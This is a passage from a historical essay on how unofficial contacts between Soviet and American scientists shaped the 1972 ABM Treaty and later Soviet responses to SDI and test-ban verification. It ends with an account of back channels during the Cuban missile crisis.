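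He added that a diplomat found it very difficult to hold his own on this question, because opponents of an agreement could make technical arguments he could not dispute. Thompson took these opponents to be the Soviet military, and gathered that there had been a long debate inside the government. This is the best contemporary evidence that someone in Moscow needed scientists such as Millionshchikov and Artsimovich, who could dispute a general's technical claims. But the letter also documents an official route by which the American case reached Kosygin, from McNamara through Dobrynin. No document of this quality has come to light for the scientists.

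### Three days in December

The Doty group met at the House of Scientists in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. The American record, in the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, lists Doty, Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, then a professor at Harvard, among the American participants. The Soviet participants at the table were Millionshchikov, Artsimovich, the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, the historian Vladimir Khvostov, the radio engineer Aleksandr Shchukin and Georgii Arbatov, who was setting up an Academy institute to study the United States. Several other men, whom the record lists by name but not by post, sat in the back row and did not speak.

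Doty began by regretting that the two sides had not been able to keep up close contact during the previous three years. The relationship had nonetheless survived since the 1964 conversations that apparently changed Millionshchikov's mind. Doty also told his hosts that although his group's members spoke as individuals, their views on strategic questions were close to the administration's and they had good contacts in government. The silent men at the back could therefore reasonably treat what they heard as a guide to American policy.

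He then set out the American position that general and complete disarmament had not been a useful way to deal with the arms race, and that mutual deterrence was "an unpleasant code by which to live" but had worked. Eight years earlier Topchiev had called Leo Szilard's version of mutual deterrence a cynical price list. Millionshchikov's group now accepted an agenda that included reducing ABM systems and keeping them "thin", meaning too small to stop a major attack. The Soviet side had proposed that wording.

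The United States had by then decided to deploy a thin system of its own, which McNamara announced in San Francisco on 18 September 1967 (*"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, Atomic Archive). Jack Ruina, an American engineer, told the meeting that it consisted of a few radars and missiles that might stop a Chinese attack but would be useless against a Soviet one. He said Soviet policy had also greatly influenced the decision, because American opponents of ABMs found it hard to argue that their country should go without them while the Soviet Union went ahead.

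Shchukin also doubted a claim central to the arms race argument, that Soviet ABMs had prompted the Americans to develop missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a separate target (MIRVs). He asked whether the Americans really meant this, and said that he disagreed. George Rathjens, another American, replied that it was actually happening and that perhaps his country was overreacting.

Khvostov was pleased that the Americans were now discussing offensive and defensive weapons together. He said that Soviet proposals had always covered both, and that he had heard something very different from the Americans at the 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Wiesner agreed that at Udaipur the Americans had only begun to assess the effects of ABMs. The Americans had moved towards the Soviet position, but the meeting cannot have caused this, because McNamara had already offered at Glassboro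 to discuss both kinds of weapon. Kosygin had not believed him. Soviet scientists now heard the same offer from people they knew and had time to question it, and Millionshchikov called it a definite advance. The meeting may have helped to clear up Kosygin's misunderstanding, but no document shows that anyone told him what the scientists had heard.

The Soviet scientists took much the same position on Vietnam as their premier. Kapitsa said in the strongest terms that the war was a great gulf between the two sides, and Millionshchikov could not imagine an agreement on arms while the war threatened to cause a military confrontation. Wiesner suggested that if the participants thought talks were urgent, they should tell their governments.

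### From the talks to the treaty

In the summer of 1968 Moscow agreed to negotiate, and Johnson announced it on 1 July. By then American and North Vietnamese negotiators were meeting in Paris, which eased one of Kosygin's stated objections. The Soviet Union was also closing the gap in long-range missiles. Doty had remarked the previous December that the number of American missiles was steady while the Soviet number was growing fast. Either development could explain the timing even if the scientists had no influence.

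Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, on the eve of the announcement of formal talks and a summit, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, under Richard Nixon, and ran for seven rounds, alternating between Helsinki and Vienna, until May 1972. Shchukin, the Doty group participant who had raised objections in December 1967, sat on the Soviet delegation. He is the best-documented link between the group and the treaty.

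The two sides soon reversed their 1967 positions. Kosygin had refused to discuss defence without offence, but by the end of 1970 Soviet negotiators were proposing a treaty on ABMs alone, and the Americans were insisting on limits to offensive missiles as well. Bargaining interests explain this reversal better than a stable theory about the dangers of defence. The United States had the better ABM technology, and the Soviet Union was adding offensive missiles at a pace that worried Washington, so each side wanted to limit the other's advantage.

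The two governments broke the deadlock through a back channel. From February 1969 Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, met privately at the White House with Kissinger, now Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger reported to Nixon and Dobrynin to the Soviet leadership, and the State Department was largely left out. Unlike scientists who were friends, each man knew that the other spoke with authority, and each could get an answer from his country's leaders. In early 1971 they worked out a compromise under which negotiators would concentrate on an ABM treaty and agree some limits on offensive weapons at the same time. The governments announced it on 20 May. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, learned of Kissinger's talks only shortly before the public did.

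Kissinger had sat through the Doty group's discussions in 1967, but his early policy suggests that they influenced him less than one might expect. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, he did not at first intend the treaty's sharp restrictions. In 1969 he and Nixon proposed Safeguard, a limited system that could stop an accidental or small attack, mainly to protect missile launchers in the northern Great Plains. Congress began to fund two sites. The two men were most concerned about Soviet intercontinental missiles, and they saw an ABM system as a bargaining chip as well as a system to build.

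Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Each country could have two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile launchers, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The governments also agreed not to develop or deploy ABMs based at sea, in the air or in space, and accepted strict limits on radars and on upgrades to anti-aircraft missiles. In 1974 they cut the allowance to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

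The treaty's terms agree only partly with the scientists' argument. The limit of a hundred interceptors at each site kept defences thin. But American theory held that defences around cities were the dangerous ones, and the treaty allowed each side to protect its capital. The two-site formula owed more to what each side already had or was building. The Soviet Union had a system around Moscow, and the United States was building one at Grand Forks in North Dakota.

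At the same summit the leaders signed an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Wilson Center's *Diverting the Arms Race* treats it as a milestone for détente, the easing of relations in the 1970s, but an imperfect piece of arms control. The agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, although Doty had said in 1967 that multiple warheads would destabilise the balance.

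### Routes to the Soviet leadership

Brezhnev, Kosygin and the members of a Soviet commission on arms control were the small group that made the decisions leading from the first American approach to the treaty. Scientists who attended Pugwash had personal or institutional connections to several of them. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences and Millionshchikov's superior there, was close to the leaders, who greatly respected him. According to the December 1967 record, Keldysh gave the Doty group lunch on its last day. He later argued at an important meeting about offensive forces that the Soviet Union should concentrate on deterrence.

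One step in this account is undocumented. Keldysh must have talked about arms control with the Academy's Pugwash scientists, but nobody has produced a record of what they told him, and he could have reached his view by himself. There is very little evidence that any scientist argued against ABMs to Brezhnev or Kosygin in person. Soviet secrecy may well explain this, in which case we can infer little from the lack of evidence.

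The argument also had less direct routes to political leaders, who knew of the split in the Soviet delegation at the 1967 Pugwash conference. A KGB officer who attended Pugwash could have reported straight to the top. Jeremy Stone, who later ran the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty, according to the *Physics Today* article *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*. None of this establishes what the leaders made of the argument, since a monitoring report could have informed them of what the Americans were saying without giving them any reason to agree.

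A change in military thinking also made Soviet leaders easier to persuade. During the 1960s Soviet strategy moved from striking first towards keeping enough forces to retaliate, which gave the American warning about first strikes more weight in Moscow. According to notes in *The emergence of cooperation*, Michael MccGwire dated the start of the change to the end of 1966, while Christopher Bluth found signs of it in Soviet articles from 1964 and 1965. Scientists may have contributed by relaying American ideas about deterrence, but much of the impetus came from the military, and the shift was too broad for a few dozen conversations to explain.

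### Who or what changed Soviet policy

The main scholars agree that the argument began in the United States. They disagree about how it reached Soviet policy and whether it was decisive.

Adler argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that the decisive step took place in Washington, when the government based its negotiations on the experts' theory of arms control, which thus became the starting point for the treaty. In this account, the theory reached Moscow through both meetings between scientists and the negotiations. Adler also lists other Soviet motives. The leaders saw that the Americans had a strong edge in technology and that MIRVs were about to change the balance. They wanted to lock in parity with the United States by treaty, strengthen détente, and move money to the civilian economy.

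Kubbig gives the meetings themselves far more credit. In his account, the Americans who came to Pugwash and the Doty group radically changed the Moscow leadership's position on ABMs, and the two networks did much to lay the intellectual and political foundations of the 1972 agreements. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues in more detail that scientists' networks influenced Soviet policy. His evidence is that the scientists had access to the leaders and campaigned when decisions were due, and that Soviet statements took up the strategic argument in the same period. He also examines the leaders' other motives and finds none of them sufficient to explain the policy. *Physics Today*'s review of the book calls the argument powerful, but notes that both governments were inclined to dismiss such scientists as amateurs.

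The third explanation does not require anyone to have changed Soviet leaders' minds about strategy. By 1972 Soviet ABM projects had gone badly, and the technology had been judged unworkable in internal assessments. If the leaders had concluded that they could not build a useful defence, they would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban. They also wanted an arms control agreement as a political success and a way to improve relations with Washington. They could then have used American language about stability because it was the easiest way to show that they were ready to deal.

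These accounts differ on what Soviet leaders believed in 1968 or 1969, when they settled their negotiating position. If they were still hopeful about ABMs, they would have given them up only for a strong reason, and the danger to stability is the best candidate. If they had already lost hope, they did not need the scientists' strategic argument to give them up. The available evidence does not settle the question. Soviet negotiators later wanted an ABM treaty even without offensive limits, but this fits both accounts, since leaders who feared American ABMs would have wanted a treaty whatever they thought of their own ABMs.

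Rani Martin, who examined the case in 2022, considers the two possibilities about equally likely. If the scientists' strategic argument could have been decisive only while the leaders remained hopeful, the chance that it was decisive is at most a half. It must be somewhat lower, because hopeful leaders might have accepted the same argument from McNamara or from American negotiators. If there was, for example, a one in three chance of that, the chance that the scientists were decisive falls to a third.

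But the calculation leaves out the possibility that scientists contributed to the Soviet leaders' pessimism about ABMs. The American case of 1964 was technical as well as strategic, and Soviet scientists may have helped convince their government that ABMs would not work. The Soviet Union's own failed projects could also have convinced it, however, and were probably more persuasive than any visitor from Harvard.

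### Six claims put to the test

Martin divided the usual arguments for unofficial diplomacy into six claims and asked how far the ABM case supported each. She relied mainly on Evangelista's evidence.

| Claim about Track II talks | Martin's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Participants come up with new policy ideas | No positive evidence |
| The talks change participants' policy preferences | Strong positive evidence |
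| Those changes would not have happened otherwise | Weak positive evidence |
| Participants change policy by relaying ideas to governments | Weak positive evidence |
| The talks share information and build relationships | None for sharing information, strong for building relationships |
| Participants improve policy by advancing solutions that both sides can accept | Weak positive evidence |

The ratings are strong for effects among the scientists and weaker for effects on governments. The rating for new ideas reflects the argument's American origin. Martin found no sign that either government used Pugwash to tell the other about its ABM plans. Ruina did describe the American system and the motives behind it at the December 1967 meeting, which complicates this finding slightly, but he was explaining a decision that McNamara had already announced. Martin also thinks that trust among the scientists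 probably did not become trust among officials.

Last, she rates the treaty's direct effect on the arms race as small. Neither government was about to build a large defence in 1972, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing afterwards. The treaty did more good by improving relations and giving the two sides a common way of talking about nuclear weapons, which reduced each side's uncertainty about the other even if one of them was partly pretending. Opposing ABMs was still sensible for scientists in 1964, who could not know that the technology would disappoint.

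Martin concluded that the treaty was a big win for Track II diplomacy, but some readers objected. A doctoral student studying the history of arms control agreements asked whether she meant that the scientists' talks were necessary or only that they helped. The student pointed out that the talks could not have been sufficient, because the treaty also took the SALT negotiations and then the channel between Kissinger and Dobrynin. Another reader saw a tension in her conclusion. If the leaders were already inclined to agree, and as likely as not would have done so anyway, then the scientists had only raised the odds of a treaty.

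She replied that without the talks the Soviet side would not have proposed extensive limits or been enthusiastic about them, but that Moscow might still have agreed to a treaty by accepting an American proposal. She thought this unlikely enough that the contribution was still very significant. Her argument requires that the scientists' own views changed, that the scientists made the difference to Soviet enthusiasm, and that this enthusiasm made the difference to the outcome. Only the change in the scientists' views has strong support.

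The doctoral student also worried that she had picked the case because it turned out well. Martin agreed that it could not show what a typical dialogue achieves, but defended the choice by arguing that a few large successes may account for most of the value. That defence makes the doubt about causation more damaging, because if the leading example has perhaps an even chance of being a success, the estimate for the whole activity is very uncertain.

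### Conditions of success

Kubbig names three conditions that made Pugwash's strategy possible. The scientists raised an issue as it was becoming important, set up lasting networks, and looked for interests that both sides shared. Martin, whose list overlaps with his, emphasises a window of opportunity, frequent contact in a community whose members trust one another, and good access to decision-makers.

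The evidence is strongest that the scientists helped by raising the issue early. American scientists took up missile defence with their Soviet colleagues in 1964, the year the Soviet Union first paraded what looked like an ABM, and before either country had committed to a large system. When Brezhnev and Kosygin later wanted an agreement, a detailed case for limiting ABMs already existed. The scientists did not create this opportunity and could not have known when it would come. They were also lucky that the weapon they campaigned against soon proved disappointing to the governments that owned it.

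The condition of shared interests helps to explain why the scientists did better than McNamara. At Glassboro he had one unfinished lunch to convince Kosygin that the United States was not trying to freeze an advantage. Doty and Wiesner could spend three days on the question. They could also admit to their Soviet hosts, as few serving officials would have, that American missile programmes were part of the problem and that the United States might be overreacting.

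Kubbig's list omits access to people in power, which may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Soviet delegates mattered because the Academy was close to the Party leadership, but that closeness also let the Party choose and supervise them. A more independent group of scientists might have spoken more freely but had no leaders to report to. On the American side, Doty's government contacts led Moscow to take him seriously, and those contacts depended partly on who was in office.

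Frequent contact has the weakest support of all, at least after 1964. By Doty's account, the two sides had hardly been in touch for three years before the December meeting, but they could still resume the argument where they had left it. A network may survive a gap that long if its members and subject stay the same.

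## How the scientists' contacts lapsed and were revived in the 1980s

The Doty group still had some contact with its Soviet counterparts in the quiet years before December 1967. The inventory of its papers, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, lists a visit to Moscow by Doty and a colleague in June 1965, cables between Doty and Millionshchikov in spring 1966, and conversations with Millionshchikov in April 1967. The two leaders kept the connection going with very little effort, but it depended on both of them remaining involved.

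### The end of the Doty group

Soviet and American members met again in 1969, 1970 and 1972. Then Millionshchikov died, and the group postponed its 1973 meeting to February 1974. It met for the last time in Moscow on 20–22 August 1975. The Ford Foundation had funded the work since 1963 and extended its grant several times, but the money ran out. The American Academy, which housed the project, mentions no quarrel. By then the two governments had been negotiating about missiles for almost six years, so an unofficial channel may have seemed less necessary.

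Some acquaintances survived the lapse. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and long-standing critic of missile defence, had gone to Moscow with the group and met Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who worked on fusion and high-powered lasers. Garwin recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that the Soviet participants sometimes all left to attend to other business in their own city. Velikhov assured the Americans that no word would be missed, which they took to mean that someone was recording them.

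Scientists also kept in touch through ordinary research. Velikhov ran the Soviet fusion programme, which worked with Western laboratories, and he often visited the plasma laboratory at Princeton. These contacts make it harder to credit the arms control meetings alone with maintaining relationships.

### A new committee

The American side broke off meetings between the US and Soviet academies of sciences in early 1980, just after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Efforts to restore contact began within months. According to a secret Soviet file in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016), the US National Academy of Sciences created its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in May 1980. Marvin Goldberger, the president of the California Institute of Technology, chaired the sixteen-member committee. In Moscow in June, and again in the United States in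 August, American representatives proposed exchanges on security.

On 16 December five secretaries of the Soviet Party's Central Committee voted to allow preliminary talks the following month. They told the Soviet Academy to submit its delegates' names and instructions for approval, much as Pugwash delegates had received directives in the 1950s. The two groups first met in June 1981, according to von Hippel, a year after the American proposal and almost six years after the last Doty meeting. This process would have been too slow for a government trying to rebuild lapsed contacts in the middle of a crisis.

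Several veterans of the earlier contacts helped revive them. Garwin, who joined the new committee, calls it a direct successor to the Doty group and names Doty among its founders. The first Soviet chairman was Nikolai Inozemtsev, who directed an institute of world economics and international relations. He is apparently the Inozemtsev whose name appears in the Doty group's inventory, which lists a dinner for him in 1966 and a visit in 1969. Velikhov succeeded him in 1982. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) lists the physicists Wolfgang Panofsky and Charles Townes among the other American members.

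The committee opened a regular bilateral channel between arms control specialists. The National Academies now describe it as having provided communication "when no other channel existed", which is too strong, since the embassies and the hotline were still working and Pugwash went on holding meetings.

At the start of 1983 Velikhov and Garwin discussed a ban on weapons that attack satellites. In August the Soviet government stopped its own tests of such weapons and proposed a treaty at the United Nations. Von Hippel credits the discussions with helping to persuade Moscow, and says the Soviet draft drew heavily on one Garwin had written with another American physicist. Podvig partly supports him in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Central Committee adviser on the defence industry. Podvig describes the proposals as an extension of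 earlier Soviet efforts and a reaction to the efforts of scientists abroad. All this happened under Yuri Andropov, eighteen months before Gorbachev came to power.

### The letter of 1983

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was a research programme on missile defences, many of them based in space. Velikhov responded that spring by organising the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, made up mostly of senior members of the Academy.

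In an open letter, the Soviet scientists asked their American colleagues whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. They recalled how American physicists had won over senior Soviet ones in the 1960s, according to Physics Today. Only the Federation of American Scientists, a group of about 5,000 members founded by veterans of the wartime bomb project, answered directly. Its director, Jeremy Stone, and its chairman, von Hippel, wrote on 18 April that they wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened.

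Von Hippel had not yet met Velikhov. On the American side, Stone knew the earlier contacts first-hand, since he had written papers for the Doty group in the early 1960s and had lobbied in Moscow for a treaty. Velikhov had by then succeeded Artsimovich as head of the fusion programme and Millionshchikov as a vice-president of the Academy. One of his three deputies, Sergei Kapitsa, was the son of the physicist who had spoken so strongly about Vietnam in December 1967. Andrei Kokoshin worked at the institute that Georgii Arbatov had been setting up at that time, and Roald Sagdeev directed the Academy's Space Research Institute. Most of the people were new, but they came from the same institutions and knew what the earlier argument had been about.

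The federation had joined a partial boycott of Soviet science over the treatment of the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, but it accepted an invitation to Moscow that November. Velikhov told von Hippel that he wanted to educate a new generation of Soviet scientists in arms control, himself included. He also wanted to reopen the old discussion with the roles reversed, with Soviet scientists trying to convince the American government, through American colleagues, that missile defence was a mistake. His committee also talked to supporters of SDI, including Edward Teller, a leading advocate. Von Hippel judged the committee's direct effect on the American debate to be negligible.

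### Advice against copying SDI

The committee had more influence at home, where the question was whether to build a Soviet equivalent. Around 1980, Velikhov had already taken part in a review that rejected a Soviet proposal for orbiting interceptors as too costly and too vulnerable. In 1984 Sagdeev and Kokoshin led a study that recommended an "asymmetric response", meaning countermeasures that would defeat an American space defence for far less than it cost to build. The same cost argument had shocked Kosygin at Glassboro, and the study now offered it to his successors as a way to save money.

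A book version appeared in Russian and English in 1986. It relied on simple physics calculations and published American descriptions of the weapons. Soviet scientists had never before openly published a technical discussion of future weapons, and angry citizens wrote to demand that the government prosecute the book's writers for giving away secrets.

In *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* (1989), Velikhov claimed that Soviet scientists had persuaded the leadership to play down missile defence in the 1970s and 1980s. Soviet documents suggest that they succeeded more slowly and less fully than he claimed. Velikhov chaired an official commission, which concluded that prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. But Podvig shows that neither its report nor the public studies stopped the defence industry from asking for a matching programme.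 Internal reports even called for more research on beam weapons, which may have helped the industry's case.

On 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the Soviet leadership approved two large research programmes, one on ground-based defences and the other on space-based defences and antisatellite weapons. Their purpose was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case a defence was needed, but they did not commit the country to deploying one.

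That September Gorbachev told *Time* magazine that missile defence was "sheer fantasy", and he later said that a tenth of the American spending would pay for a system to frustrate SDI. According to Physics Today, most of the Soviet programmes ended over the next two years. Podvig agrees that the Soviet Union found ways to avoid a matching race and turned to advanced missiles and antisatellite systems. The government eventually moved in the direction the scientists had advised, but only after first deciding otherwise. Disappointing Soviet experience with beam weapons could have led to the same result, as the failure of earlier ABM projects may have done before 1972.

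### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was a halt to Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985. The Reagan administration refused to join, arguing among other things that nobody could verify it. Underground explosions shake the earth much as earthquakes do, and American weapons laboratories had long claimed that distant instruments might fail to distinguish small explosions from small earthquakes. Instruments near the test site would distinguish them much better, but to allow this the Soviet government would have to admit foreigners to one of its most secret regions.

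In autumn 1985, on a bus after a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov told von Hippel that Moscow might allow an outside group to do this. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, was working on a similar plan but had no way to reach Soviet scientists. He wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev for permission, learned that the Soviet foreign ministry found his proposal unacceptable, and was ready to give up. Stone then suggested trying the Academy and invited him to a March 1986 meeting in Virginia with its representatives, who welcomed the idea.

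The difference between the two routes was clear again in April, when von Hippel went with a delegation of parliamentarians to see the new foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The two sides drank tea, exchanged polite statements and parted. Von Hippel then took the delegation to Velikhov, who immediately asked whether they had any good ideas. Velikhov and von Hippel agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow the next month. As the delegation drove away, one of the parliamentarians said, "You scientists can talk to each other!"

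Three groups brought plans to the workshop. Cochran's organisation took on the work because it could raise private money, while the other two needed the American government's cooperation. It used the other groups' design and scientific director. Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend, signed for the Academy, and urged the Americans to come back in about a month. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986 and began to set up three stations around the test site at Semipalatinsk.

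Velikhov later told von Hippel that many members of the Politburo had objected to letting foreigners in when the Soviet Union was getting nothing in return. When Gorbachev asked whether the project should go ahead, Velikhov answered that the Americans were already there. The story is secondhand and reflects well on Velikhov. If it is roughly true, taking a few months to find the right people might have kept the project from going ahead.

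That August the US House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same, but the Senate did not support a halt until six years later. The testimony of an opponent, Colonel Ed Nawrocki, is more telling than the participants' praise. Nawrocki, who worked for Richard Perle at the Pentagon, explained that officials there had made verification their main public objection to a test ban, and that the project threatened to undermine that objection.

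### Sakharov at the Moscow forum

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev would agree to missile cuts only if Reagan kept SDI within the ABM Treaty for ten years, and Reagan refused. Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was then in his seventh year of exile in the closed city of Gorky, where the leadership had sent him after he denounced the invasion of Afghanistan. Gorbachev let him return to Moscow that December, two months before Velikhov and von Hippel held a scientists' forum on disarmament there.

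von Hippel (2017), in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, describes visiting Sakharov's flat with Stone on 11 February 1987. Stone urged him to tell Gorbachev to ignore SDI and take the reductions. Sakharov replied that he had been thinking along the same lines. The KGB was recording the conversation and later passed a partial transcript to Gorbachev. Sakharov had learned at least part of the case against missile defence from print, because his famous essay of 1968 cites an article on the subject that Garwin and Hans Bethe had published in *Scientific American* that year.

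At the forum he argued that SDI would never amount to a serious military capability, so the Soviet Union should stop making arms cuts conditional on limits to it. Some Soviet strategists strongly criticised him. Von Hippel included the recommendation in his summary of the forum at the Kremlin, with Gorbachev in the audience. On 26 February the Politburo decided to separate medium-range missiles in Europe from the other issues, and in December Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles.

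Gorbachev wrote that year that his discussions at the forum had made a great impression on him and that he had talked over the results with the Politburo before it decided. But his adviser Alexander Yakovlev had sent him a memo the day before the meeting, arguing for the same step mainly on the basis of public opinion in Europe and the United States. According to von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*, Velikhov and Sagdeev had also already made Sakharov's case to Gorbachev. The decision covered only the medium-range missiles, which was less than Sakharov wanted. Sakharov probably made it easier for Gorbachev to defend a concession that several advisers already favoured.

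### Old contacts and a new leader

Almost everyone who has told this story took part in it. Von Hippel wrote or co-wrote most of the accounts, some of them with Sagdeev, Cochran and Garwin. The accounts differ on some details. One has Sagdeev leading the Soviet delegation in Virginia, and another has Kokoshin. The participants also want successors, and in 2026 three of them said they were writing to encourage younger physicists. Podvig's documents are the main outside check on these accounts, and they show that the scientists' advice took effect more slowly than the participants suggest.

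Gorbachev clearly mattered more to the outcome than the scientists did. Between 1981 and early 1985 the scientists met, wrote and advised, but apart from the pause in antisatellite tests they could point to little change in policy. Official negotiations broke down in late 1983. Within two years of Gorbachev taking office, American instruments were in Kazakhstan and he had made an offer on medium-range missiles. Velikhov had accompanied him to London in December 1984 and had become a close adviser, so what American scientists told Velikhov could now reach Gorbachev in a day.

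Von Hippel knew that the reformers were also using him as a foreign voice for proposals they already favoured, and he suspected that they liked his organisation's name because it suggested that it represented all American scientists. Gorbachev announced his test moratorium without any American group to verify it. He might well have found other foreigners to help him, but probably not as quickly, and the project seems to have needed speed in the summer of 1986.

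The revival took its subject, its institutions and a few well-placed people, above all Stone, from the old contacts. Newcomers could use these contacts too. Cochran, who had the money and the plan for the seismic stations, had never belonged to the Doty group, but he needed only one telephone call to somebody who knew whom to ask.

### Keeping a network alive

By late 1989 the Soviet committee's future was in doubt again, this time because its founders had taken on larger roles. Velikhov sat on the Party's Central Committee and ran the country's leading nuclear institute, while Sagdeev was campaigning to reform the Academy. The committee had permission to hire seventeen full-time researchers, but von Hippel wondered whether junior staff could replace well-connected amateurs. That September it held a school on arms control for twenty-four Soviet physics students and a group of young foreigners,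 to train successors before they were needed.

The scientists stayed friends into old age, but they lost their access to government. According to Sagdeev, Gorbachev asked Velikhov in 1989 to chair the new parliament's committee on the armed forces, but the defence industry had him replaced with its own man. By the end of 1991, the government that had listened to the scientists no longer existed. Cochran was asked in 2024 whom he would work with in Moscow now. He said there was nobody, and that one might have to wait until Vladimir Putin was gone. He and his co-authors still advise young scientists to build international networks in the meantime, because few people in early 1985 expected the reforms that followed.

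Soviet and American scientists' arguments about missile defence took much less effort to maintain than their personal contacts. Sakharov could read Garwin and Bethe in 1968, and Velikhov's committee could remind Americans in 1983 of what their elders had said, without anyone having kept up a friendship.

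## Unofficial messengers in the Cuban missile crisis and over Vietnam

Scientists from East and West had met at Pugwash conferences in Cambridge, England, in August 1962 and in London in September (Dyson 1962, *Pugwash 1962*), shortly before the Cuban missile crisis broke out in October. If experts knowing each other could help while leaders were deciding about war, that month was a good time for it to do so. Journalists, intelligence officers, a magazine editor and the president's brother also carried messages during the crisis, and some of them left much better records than the scientists did.

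On 16 October McGeorge Bundy told President Kennedy that the CIA had identified Soviet missile bases in Cuba. Kennedy and a group of advisers known as ExComm debated what to do, and on the evening of 22 October he announced a naval blockade of the island on television. On 26 October Nikita Khrushchev sent him a private letter implying that the crisis could end if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Khrushchev broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the Americans remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That day a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw his missiles.

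Kennedy and Khrushchev had no hotline yet. Their letters went through their embassies, which took hours, so a private messenger could save time.

### Bolshakov and the Kennedys

Georgi Bolshakov, a colonel in the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, first came to Washington posing as a reporter. Usdin (2018), in *Diplomatic Back Channels Were Once Seen as a Good Thing*, traces his contacts there to 1951, when he befriended Frank Holeman of the New York *Daily News*. Holeman was also a friend of Richard Nixon, then vice-president, who encouraged the connection. In 1958, when Khrushchev was pressing the West over Berlin, Holeman and another GRU officer passed messages between Nixon and Khrushchev. Usdin thinks the messages helped calm the dispute and smoothed the way for Nixon's visit to Moscow.

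In May 1961 Holeman introduced Bolshakov to Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother. The two men met more than forty times in fifteen months, and Kennedy took no notes. He ignored FBI warnings that he was dealing with a professional intelligence officer. In August 1962 the president called Bolshakov to the White House and told him he had ordered American forces to stop aerial inspections of Soviet ships bound for Cuba, to lower tension. Bolshakov flew to Russia the next day and briefed Khrushchev in person.

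Khrushchev used Bolshakov to mislead the Kennedys, although few unofficial contacts have had better access. Bolshakov was one of several people who assured them that the arms going to Cuba were defensive. Robert Kennedy later called the assurances "one gigantic fabric of lies" and admitted that the Americans had also fooled themselves. The official channel was no more reliable. Robert Kennedy recalled that when he warned Ambassador Dobrynin on 4 September about missiles in Cuba, Dobrynin told him it would never happen. Dobrynin was still denying that there were any missiles on 23 October. The historian Mark White says Dobrynin was not deliberately lying, because Khrushchev had not told him about them.

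On 23 October, the day after the president's speech, Robert Kennedy used the connection again, this time through Charles Bartlett, a columnist and family friend. White writes that Kennedy sent Bartlett to tell Bolshakov that the administration was furious about the deception but wanted to avoid an invasion and work through the United Nations. Holeman, another journalist, also saw Bolshakov that day and told him that people in the Justice Department were interested in removing the Jupiters from Turkey and Italy if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba. White thinks Robert Kennedy may have been behind this message too.

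According to an analysis in the magazine The American Interest, Bolshakov reported to Moscow that both journalists had raised the trade, which the president had apparently not authorised. The day before, the president had told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that he would discuss the Jupiters only after the Soviet Union had agreed to remove its missiles. Robert Kennedy did not mention the offer when he described the day's contacts to the president that evening, in a conversation the president secretly recorded. He may have misunderstood his brother's position, or the journalists may have garbled a two-stage proposal. On this reading, Bolshakov's report and a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann, who proposed the same trade on 24 October, probably led Khrushchev to make his public demand on 27 October. The demand made a settlement look further off, because the Turkish government was bound to reject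 it at once.

If so, the message made a decision worse. But the link is an inference. The Jupiters were an obvious thing for Moscow to ask for, and President Kennedy told his advisers on 27 October that they had known for a week that the demand might come. A Soviet leader who wanted something to show for a retreat probably didn't need a journalist to suggest it.

### Lunch at the Occidental

John Scali, an ABC News correspondent, had been meeting a Soviet embassy official called Aleksandr Fomin for over a year. Fomin's real name was Feklisov, and he headed the KGB station in Washington. Scali reported every meeting to the FBI. On Friday 26 October Feklisov telephoned and asked Scali to meet him urgently, and they had lunch at 1:30 p.m. at the Occidental Restaurant.

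Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had asked what he thought of a settlement with three parts:

- the Soviet Union would dismantle its bases under United Nations supervision;
- Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons again;
- the United States would pledge not to invade Cuba.

Rusk thought this was the first concrete offer from the Soviet leadership. Khrushchev's private letter arrived late that afternoon, and in the letter alone he promised little. He offered to declare that ships bound for Cuba carried no weapons, and wrote that if the Americans promised not to invade, Soviet military specialists would no longer be needed there. American officials read the letter together with Scali's report and concluded that Khrushchev had made an acceptable offer.

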